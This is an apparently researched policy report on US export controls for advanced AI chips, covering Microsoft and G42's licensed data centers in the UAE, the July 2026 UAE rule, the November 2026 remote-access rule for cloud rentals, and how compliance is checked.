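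The bar on personnel is easier to check than the training ban, since an officer can compare badges and staff records with the lists. It is unclear whether the bar also covered people who connected to the facility remotely. To check the training ban, an officer would have to know what each customer was computing. As reported, the ban did not cover inference, which means running an already trained model. CSIS found that Microsoft was building its Emirati data centers mainly for inference, so the ban would have affected only a small part of their expected use.

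G42 showed the four researchers documents that listed other license requirements, including inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to notify BIS of any noncompliance. Lawyers and researchers have to rely on sources like these because US export-control law generally keeps license information confidential.

Microsoft disclosed the quantities in November 2025. Under the Biden administration's licenses it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, using a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more, this time as GB300s, one of Nvidia's newest processors. If Microsoft calculated the equivalents by TPP, the total comes to:

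81,900 × 4,992 ≈ 409 million TPP

That equals about 26,000 H100s, or 34 times the computing power at which BIS now requires a license for remote access. An officer counting chips would need the number of physical chips, which Microsoft has not published. The 60,400 "A100s" are probably fewer than 10,000 physical chips, because a GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100.

Microsoft says the September 2025 licenses came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which it has not described. Smith called them "very strict conditions", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule may be the best public guide to these conditions. Morgan Lewis notes that the administration has applied many of that rule's security and know-your-customer requirements case by case. If so, Microsoft had to meet something close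 to the published standards for validated end-users, though outsiders cannot confirm this.

### The 2025 framework and the chips for G42 and Humain

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, links the framework to an Emirati commitment to match its AI projects at home with investments in US AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's sources said that the US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia also contained terms to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology to adversaries, but did not describe those terms.

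At first, BIS approved chips only for American companies working in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle. On 19 November 2025, it extended the approvals to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) puts the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion.

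Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS promised to monitor compliance. The department said BIS "is engaging with the companies" on the requirements, which suggests that some details were still unsettled when it announced the approvals. The department has not published the requirements. Humain had separately promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

The approved quantities were small compared with the companies' plans. Humain announced on the same day that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its approval covered about 6 percent. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. A GB300 draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's capacity. At the end of 2025, BIS could therefore still refuse most of the chips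 the campus would need.

The main known safeguard at the campus is G42's own "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance rules that covers the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). G42 says the rules have approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, and Al Kaissi said they grew out of the assurance agreement. One part addresses physical diversion of the chips, and another addresses access to the systems over a network. G42 has not published the rules or the approval, so it's hard to tell how much BIS examined.

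The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first shipments of Nvidia chips had arrived. He presumably meant the first since the new approvals, because Microsoft's chips had been in the country for some time.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the terms for the whole country in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule took effect on 10 July, and BIS published it in the Federal Register on 14 July. BIS cited as its reasons the UAE's support for the United States in the war with Iran, its investments in America and its own export controls.

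The rule moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and out of D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. It put the country into A:5, a group of close partners that receive many controlled goods without individual licenses. BIS was then enforcing its license requirement for advanced chips only in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the move alone would have let every company in the UAE buy them without a license. BIS therefore kept a separate license requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients on a new list, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. According to Holland & Knight, the remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires a license for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved recipients.

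| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a license for advanced chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors | No | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None |
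| Other companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | None |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Suppose Core42 buys 1,000 servers without a license and later sells 100 of them to a bank in Dubai. The sale is an in-country transfer to an end user not on the list, so it needs a license. If Core42 keeps the servers and rents them to the bank, it probably doesn't need a license, because BIS has generally not treated a cloud customer as receiving the chips. However, large rentals to Chinese companies have needed a license since November 2026.

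The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, counted from 10 July 2026. It ends on 6 April 2027, the date BIS printed in the regulation. Counting from publication on 14 July would wrongly give 10 April.

BIS explained that if the two companies do not become "U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply to stay on the list. The note in the regulation is stricter because it ends their authorization automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. G42 might therefore need a notice from BIS even if it becomes a U.S. company.

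BIS also did not define a "U.S. company". According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Another possibility is a separate unit for its most sensitive work, with its own US-controlled board.

These versions differ greatly in how much they would help someone checking on the chips. Incorporation in Delaware would give the government an American company to sue, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control it. If the majority owner were American, US authorities could demand records from the people who made the decisions and punish them in US courts. Emirati officials had indicated before the rule that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips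 for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. In November 2026 G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements.

When another company in the UAE asks to join the list, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The VEU program required a unanimous vote of four departments, including Defense and Energy, which have no formal role in this decision. BIS has given applicants no guidance on what evidence to submit, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

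### What the exemption did to the license conditions

BIS writes its conditions into export licenses, so it loses that way of setting them when it stops requiring a license. It expected the UAE rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. For each of those applications, BIS could have barred certain personnel, limited customers or required a right of inspection. According to World Journal's *川普放寬阿聯AI晶片出口管制 國安鷹派憂中國走後門*, the rule also does not limit how many chips the approved recipients can buy.

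The exemption may also affect chips that are already in the UAE. A general provision of the EAR releases companies from license conditions once they could receive the same goods without a license. If it applies here, the conditions BIS placed on Microsoft's and G42's chips may have lapsed in July 2026. BIS does not appear to have addressed the question publicly.

The EAR still prohibit certain uses and users even when a company is on the list, according to an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq. The assurance agreement still binds G42 and Microsoft. The UAE has also made commitments to Washington, and BIS can amend its list.

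Al Kaissi denied that G42 would relax its security after the rule and said it would still implement the safeguards it had designed with the US government and Microsoft. G42 has good reason to do so until April 2027, when BIS will probably review its record. But Microsoft may now be the only party that can enforce much of what BIS could once enforce as a license condition.

### Who checks the commitments

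Several parties have looked at parts of the arrangement, but the public has seen almost none of their results.

| Commitment | Who checks it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| G42 keeps Chinese firms from training models | Microsoft, under the assurance agreement | Statements by the companies |
| Microsoft keeps barred personnel out | Microsoft, which answers to BIS | Press reports of the condition |
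| G42 secures its data centers | G42, Microsoft and, according to Semafor, Defense Department contractors | The CSIS report's account of one visit |
| G42 removes Huawei equipment | Microsoft staff | What they told CSIS |
| Chips stay with permitted recipients | UAE authorities and a BIS export control officer | No results for AI data centers |
| Companies on the list deserve their status | Commerce, after consulting State and the White House | The list |

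The CSIS report is the most detailed independent account, though the UAE embassy helped arrange the CSIS team's trip. G42 and Microsoft representatives told the team that the data center they toured was as secure as typical commercial sites in the United States, and the team saw nothing to contradict this. The tour could not settle whether commercial security would be enough against a hostile state, but the team doubted that it would.

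G42 also told the researchers that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog for information systems. FedRAMP High, the standard in the AI Diffusion Rule, uses roughly 400 controls from the same catalog. The comparison is rough, because G42 also has to meet license requirements and its own standard policies. The researchers concluded that they could not judge the controls without knowing how G42 had implemented them.

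G42 also had a co-owner in Khazna, which develops Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE. According to CSIS, G42 held 60 percent of the company and the state-owned telecommunications company e& held 40 percent. In February 2024, e& signed an agreement with Huawei to reduce the energy use of its networks and data centers. This doesn't mean that Huawei has access to Microsoft's chips, but an inspector who wanted to rule it out would also have to look at e& and its contractors, whereas the known commitments come from G42.

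BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, so American officials can visit these sites. If Stargate UAE fills its first gigawatt with GB300s, it will have about 500,000 of them in some 7,000 racks. The officer could still find out whether many racks were missing by inspecting a few dozen at random. Those inspections would not resolve Washington's main worry about G42, which is who might use the chips while they are in Abu Dhabi.

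### The case for the Gulf exports

Supporters believe the United States can get security concessions from the UAE because China can't match American chips. Their best evidence is that G42 removed Huawei equipment worth well over a billion dollars, by its own estimate, to work with American companies. One senior Emirati official told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for the UAE's approach to China in AI, although others said the country would keep its wider trade with China.

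Microsoft executives also argued that once the UAE had built its systems around American technology, it would find it hard to switch back. CSIS was skeptical because G42 already bought from several chipmakers and had designed its systems to work with different kinds of chips, and because a rich company can hire engineers to overcome the technical obstacles to switching.

The leverage argument is stronger for the 2024 and 2025 licenses than for the July 2026 rule. G42 sold its Chinese stakes and began removing hardware when it could not get the chips it wanted. BIS has now lifted the quantity limit for nine months, during which G42 can order far more than 35,000 chips. Supporters can answer that the April 2027 deadline preserves the threat of a cutoff, since a 5-gigawatt campus will need new chips for years. That is a fair point if G42 believes BIS would let the approval expire.

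Andrew Feldman, head of the American chipmaker Cerebras, praised the rule for keeping a close ally within the American technology system. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, told Congress it was "one of the most significant achievements of the administration".

### The critics' objections and the replies

McCaul's complaint about secrecy still applies after the 2024 deal. A company can reasonably refuse to publish the layout of its security systems because doing so would help an attacker. That risk does not explain why the public can't know who audits G42, how often, and whether it has ever failed an audit.

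Commerce Department staff warned in 2025 that looser controls on the UAE could make it easier for China to get sensitive technology, according to a Politico report cited in Mail.ru's *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*. They wrote that G42 used Huawei equipment and services and relied on unprotected systems that outsiders could enter. Senior officials, including Kessler, reportedly ignored the advice.

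These warnings conflict with G42's claim that it had removed its Chinese hardware. The staff may have relied on old information, or G42 may have kept more Huawei equipment than the visiting researchers heard about. An independent inventory of G42's data centers could show which is true, but none is public.

Other critics thought BIS had rewarded the UAE for the wrong thing. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the country's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data center secure. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but that is weaker evidence than a record of successful inspections. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the Megaspeed listing, warned that the UAE would become a back door to American technology for China and that the exports would worsen a shortage of AI chips in the United States. Leber,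 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls.

Democrats in Congress also suspect a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family started, for $500 million. MGX, the company the rule singles out for favorable review, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme", and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

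The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kessler told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with members of the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. There is no public evidence that the investment caused the rule. The administration could more easily rebut the suspicion if it had published the security findings behind its decision.

The threat to take G42 off the list also depends on BIS's willingness to act. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites four former Commerce officials, all anonymous. One said that BIS's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that its directors did nothing. Another spoke of an "inexplicable refusal" to use the department's national security powers. BIS added nothing to the Entity List for more than a year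 before it listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026. Dropping G42 would be harder than listing Megaspeed, because G42 is at the center of a campus that both governments have promoted and that OpenAI is counting on.

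## How does the United States check who uses chips through the cloud?

Microsoft's contract with G42 bars Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi. Until November 2026, no general US rule required other data center operators to make a similar promise, so a company in Beijing could rent chips from them that it could not lawfully buy.

### Why renting was not an export

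In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to firms that rent out computing capacity for storing data or running programs. BIS (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion the following January that the service fell outside the EAR. BIS restated this view in a later opinion about online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also reaffirmed its position in 2014.

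The October 2023 headquarters rule covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but did not specify whether that included chips that the entity rented in someone else's data center.

Data centers in Southeast Asia grew quickly under this reading. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above their usual economic rank. The article attributes some of this to suspected smuggling, but suggests there was little reason to smuggle chips when Chinese customers could apparently rent the same computing power lawfully.

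### Partial measures in 2025 and 2026

BIS first addressed rented chips in a May 2025 policy statement, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The warning relied on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it did not cover a Chinese retailer training a model to recommend products. Suppliers would also rarely know what a cloud provider's customer planned to do with a model.

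Guidance from the same month told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China went further in checking customers' identities. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips in favor of case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X barely qualifies at about 20,900.

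BIS wanted independent evidence about the hardware, so it requires the laboratory that tests each shipment to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. The laboratory may test a sample of the chips if it chooses the sample itself. The test shows whether the chips are as powerful as the exporter claimed, and could catch an attempt to ship a stronger model under an H200 license.

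The evidence about customers comes from the companies making the sale. The applicant must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its cloud customers and secures the site. The applicant must also list remote users from the eight places named in the rule, including China. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but did not commit to visits.

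For most of 2026, BIS could learn more about the remote users of an H200 in Shanghai than about the remote users of an H200 in Malaysia, where a local operator could buy the chip without a license.

BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters rule resolved the uncertainty about purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad. But these companies could still rent capacity from data centers outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

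### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

BIS describes the rule of 19 November 2026 as a "logical extension of existing controls." It reasons that a company that may not own large numbers of advanced chips should not get the same computing power by renting them.

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license if a supplier knows that its chips or servers are going to a data center that exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for customers from Macau or the D:5 countries, or will exceed it. BIS counts "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. National Law Review works out what the threshold means in hardware:

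| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B300-generation chips (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each, or 760 chips in total, would exceed the threshold. The small-order exemption in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was more than twice as large.

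The threshold is based on computing capacity, regardless of how long a company rents the chips. Read literally, it lets a Chinese company rent 757 H100s all year without a license but requires one if the company rents 758 for an afternoon. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will also take fewer chips to reach it with each new generation.

BIS will review applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial it applied in January to Chinese-owned companies abroad that want to buy the same chips.

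### Linked sites and intermediaries

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer across several buildings.

The rule does not make clear whether an operator must also add up its customers' computing power, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 1,000 H100s at a data center in Germany. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million, so it is unclear whether the operator needs a license.

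A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected operators. For example, if it rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators, each would provide about 11.1 million TPP, which would not exceed the threshold, and none would know that the company had 7,000 in total. The company would struggle to train one large model across ten separate sites because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it could run many smaller jobs. BIS can tell individual companies that they need a license for particular shipments, but this would help only if BIS noticed the pattern.

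The rule also covers computing power that reaches a barred company through an intermediary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS includes cases where the data center's customer is not Chinese but trains or helps train AI models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. The last case could be very broad. For example, an AI company that rents 760 H100s in Frankfurt might sell a Chinese retailer access to its chatbot. The data center would then have to decide whether to count all 760 chips or only the small share of their capacity used to answer the retailer's questions.

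The new section does not cover chips in the United States because nobody has exported them, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this requirement. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt, as WilmerHale points out.

### What suppliers have to ask

Under most license requirements that depend on knowledge, a supplier that asks no questions may learn nothing that would require it to apply. The November rule tries to remove the advantage of not asking. BIS expects suppliers to obtain information about a data center's know-your-customer checks and to produce it on request. If a data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information, that is a warning sign that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships.

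Suppose a German data center orders 100 servers from a computer maker in Taiwan. The data center already rents 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP, to a company in Singapore. The maker asks who owns the Singapore company, and the data center replies that its contracts are confidential. If the maker ships without a license, BIS can presume it knew that the Singapore company was a front for a Chinese one. The maker could try to rebut that presumption, but getting an answer before shipping would be safer.

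Even when suppliers don't need a license, they must also tell the recipient that any later change to a restricted use requires BIS authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that has received this notice will find it hard to claim it didn't know the rule if it later signs a large Chinese customer.

Suppliers also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The *de minimis* provision of the EAR normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters can't rely on it if they know of the prohibited use.

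BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, in which it sees no comparable security threat. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems with generative models don't qualify, and companies must report their use of the exemption to BIS.

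### Existing customers

Under the rule, a data center that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese customers has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to keep serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that continues without one may face "future export restrictions", which could cut it off from new chips. BIS did not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale infers that it means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

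BIS also claims that some of these rentals already broke the rules. According to WilmerHale, BIS now holds that the 2023 headquarters rule required a license if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. The older rule has no minimum size, so it can apply to data centers below the new threshold. The table shows how the two tests would apply if a supplier rented H100s to a single Chinese company, assuming the supplier knew about the rentals.

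| Chips in the data center | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over half of the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

Under BIS's reading, the supplier of the data center with 600 chips would have needed a license starting in November 2023. Supplying the company with 2,000 chips at a larger site did not raise this licensing problem until November 2026.

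Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", with good reason, because BIS's advice since 2009 had suggested the opposite and the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote users. BIS can answer that its earlier advice was about the cloud service, while the 2023 rule was about shipping the chips. That reading is possible, but companies had little reason to expect it.

In its interpretation, BIS says that companies that broke the older rule "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", so a supplier must decide whether to report sales that it thought were legal. If those sales did break the rules, General Prohibition 10 could also bar anyone who knows about them from servicing or financing the chips. Investigators looking at Megaspeed could ask whether Chinese customers used more than half of the capacity at any of its data centers, even if every chip is still in place.

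### The five countries

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the recipient plans to use the chips. It also lets BIS attach conditions, such as a right of inspection or a duty to report customers, to sales that previously needed no license.

In return for exempting US-owned recipients, BIS requires monthly reports on the items, their TPP, the companies involved and the destination, according to Legal 500. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both say the supplier must. Reporting by the supplier fits the exemption better because the exemption concerns shipments.

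The reports give BIS a separate count from sellers, which an officer needs to check an operator's inventory. They would reveal a discrepancy faster than the half-yearly reports planned under Data Center VEU. But they contain little about cloud customers, and American companies still need a license to rent more than a certain amount of capacity to Chinese customers.

### Who holds the records

BIS gets some information directly from license applications, monthly reports and reports on recommender systems. But for most data centers outside the five countries, it relies on records that private companies collect and keep. The data center checks its customers, the server maker checks the data center's procedures, and BIS can ask the server maker for the file. BIS may also learn of a violation from an informant, an end-use check or a company's own disclosure, and can then impose a fine or refer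 the case to prosecutors.

This arrangement covers far more transactions than BIS could examine itself. Each BIS export control officer does about three checks a week, while every supplier of advanced chips now has a legal reason to question every data center it sells to. A large American or Taiwanese manufacturer will probably ask careful questions because it has a lot to lose from an enforcement case.

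Smaller resellers may have less to lose, and every company in the chain earns money from the sale. The customer pays the data center that is supposed to screen it, and the data center pays the supplier. For H200 sales to China, BIS required a laboratory with no financial interest in the transaction to test the chips. The November rule doesn't require a comparable outside auditor for its customer checks.

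Suppliers must also question companies that they may never have dealt with. Nvidia, for example, knows little about buyers beyond the computer makers it sells to. The rule therefore puts much of the work on whichever company sells to the data center. Existing contracts may not give that company, or the data center, a right to the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will have to renegotiate contracts with their customers, who may then have to do the same with their own customers.

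### Checking the customer

Customer records can be good evidence of identity because some of them come from sources other than the customer. A company register may show who owns the Singapore company in the example, and bank records show who pays its bills. The operator can also see where people log in from. If the company claims to do research for a hospital in Singapore but all its users connect from Beijing, the operator should ask why.

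BIS wants these checks to go further than the license test, which depends on a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. The checks must also cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from Macau and the D:5 countries. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore company, the company might not need a license, but the data center should know about the fund. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

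Other kinds of influence are harder to find. A share register would not show loans like those that Alibaba reportedly made to Megaspeed. A friend or former employee could also own a company on behalf of a Chinese firm. Careful checks can make front companies more expensive and leave more evidence for prosecutors, but can't rule them out.

The amount of computing power a customer uses is easier to work out from bills and system logs, because the TPP of each type of chip is known. The total is harder to calculate when data centers are linked, because a customer's work may move between them from hour to hour.

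### Checking the computation

The threshold lets BIS avoid asking what most customers compute. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes therefore needs a license, just as a Chinese AI laboratory would. A laboratory that rents 500 does not need one, unless it uses more than half of the data center or another rule applies. BIS can consider the difference between the carmaker and the laboratory when it reviews their applications, but it will mostly have to rely on their own descriptions.

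Customer checks can't establish whether a rental qualifies for the exemption for recommender systems. For example, a Chinese social media company might rent 5,000 H100s in Germany, and the data center might report that the company uses them only to recommend videos, but the same chips could train a language model.

An officer could look for indirect evidence in the operator's power and network records, which would show when the chips were busy. A system that recommends videos to users in one region should be busiest when those users are awake, while a large training run usually keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks. But recommender systems also need training, so weeks of steady use would not prove that the company had broken the conditions.

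Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the customer's system, such as its software, activity logs or stored models. Many operators rent out whole servers and don't see what customers run on them. Customers also have good reasons to keep their code and data private. The rule requires a report to BIS but, as the law firms describe it, no independent inspection of the system.

The same difficulty arises with intermediaries. A data center may be able to confirm that an AI company in Singapore has no Chinese owners, but to find out whether the company is training a model for a client in Shanghai, it would need to see the company's contracts or get an honest answer.

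### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS presents the new requirement as an end-use control on chips, like many of its older rules. Critics see it as a control on a service, which BIS had long placed outside the EAR.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. If a Taiwanese company sends servers to Germany, the servers are subject to the EAR, and BIS has often made license requirements depend on what a buyer will do with the goods. The argument is weaker when a data center signs a Chinese customer after delivery, because BIS has to treat the new rental as a transfer even though the chips never moved. However, the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, which supports BIS's argument.

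The law is hardest to apply to existing services. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024 has neither exported anything nor changed the chips' use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a license for such a service would lift. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with future export restrictions, since it clearly has the power to refuse them new chips.

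Congress could have settled the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale quotes lawmakers who described it as an expansion of BIS's authority. A court could take this as a sign that BIS lacked the power before. BIS could reply that agencies often want Congress to confirm powers they already have. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

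Another obstacle to challenging the rule is that the 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies' rules. A company would probably have to show that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the rule is unreasonable.

### Objections and deadlines

Law firms that advise chip suppliers and cloud companies have raised practical objections. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous, partly because operators must reliably measure the computing power they provide across all their customers. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity. These firms' clients would benefit from a looser rule, but the uncertainty about separate customers is a real problem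 for anyone trying to comply.

BIS's (2026) main argument for the rule was that the old arrangement let companies circumvent its hardware controls by using data centers in other countries. This is a strong argument for regulating large rentals, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 12,000,000 TPP or why operators should have only 90 days.

BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. If so, companies seeking changes may need to persuade the White House as well as BIS.

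The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Suppliers with shipments already on the way had until 19 December 2026 to complete them under the old rules. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, 29 days before the 17 February deadline for operators with existing Chinese customers to have their licenses. BIS could amend the rule or extend the deadline in that time, but an operator that waits to find out may not get a license by then.

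## Why do host governments and cloud companies accept US checks, and when do they refuse?

BIS can require a supplier to ask a foreign data center who its customers are, but it can't make the data center answer or let an officer in. Many operators cooperate anyway because they want American chips, and their governments want the investment that comes with them. How much checking they will tolerate depends on how badly they need the chips and how burdensome the checks are.

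### The bargain

In return for chips, an operator lets US officials visit, reports on its equipment and turns some customers away. Whether this is a good deal for the operator depends on:

- V, the extra profit it expects from American chips compared with the best it could get elsewhere;
- q, the chance that it would lose the American chips if it refused the checks;
- c, the cost of the checks, including staff, lost customers and disclosed secrets.

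An operator that accepts the checks gains V − c. An operator that refuses keeps the chips with probability 1 − q, so it can expect (1 − q) × V. Accepting is better when

q × V > c

Suppose a data center operator in Johor expects to earn $100 million more with American chips than with Chinese ones, and the checks would cost it $5 million. The operator should accept the checks if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5 percent chance of losing the chips. If better Chinese chips cut the advantage to $10 million, it should accept only if that chance is above 50 percent. Governments face a similar choice, but they also consider the political harm of letting foreign officials inspect companies on their territory.

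In 2024, Gulf buyers had much to gain from choosing American chips over Chinese ones. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS researchers that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. The researchers also thought China could not make enough advanced chips to equip large data centers abroad. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, disagreed in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). He argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that Chinese companies would gladly supply them with state subsidies. If he was right, a host would lose little by refusing US checks. But G42 scrapped Chinese hardware that had cost it well over a billion dollars, which it probably would not have done if Chinese chips had been a good alternative. Chinese chips may have improved since then.

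The threat of denial was also credible. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE before it received its licenses in September 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, said, "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were." G42 was still waiting for its own licenses in early November.

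The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on governments. When BIS reviews license applications for Malaysia and the four other newly added countries, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, so a government that ignored a few rogue data centers could put its other exports at risk.

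### The UAE

Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the reasons for the controls. One said the United States could not be expected to "shoot itself in the foot" over AI. A G42 executive called his company "just collateral damage" in the competition with China and even supported making American companies wait, for example, six months before exporting their newest chips. The officials and the executive wanted licenses and were talking to researchers from Washington, so they had reason to sound agreeable. But G42 had acted on its position by removing hardware.

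The executive complained that G42 was losing customers to companies with looser controls. He wanted the United States to standardize its requirements and apply them worldwide. That would lower the cost to G42, because its customers could no longer avoid the checks by going to a competitor.

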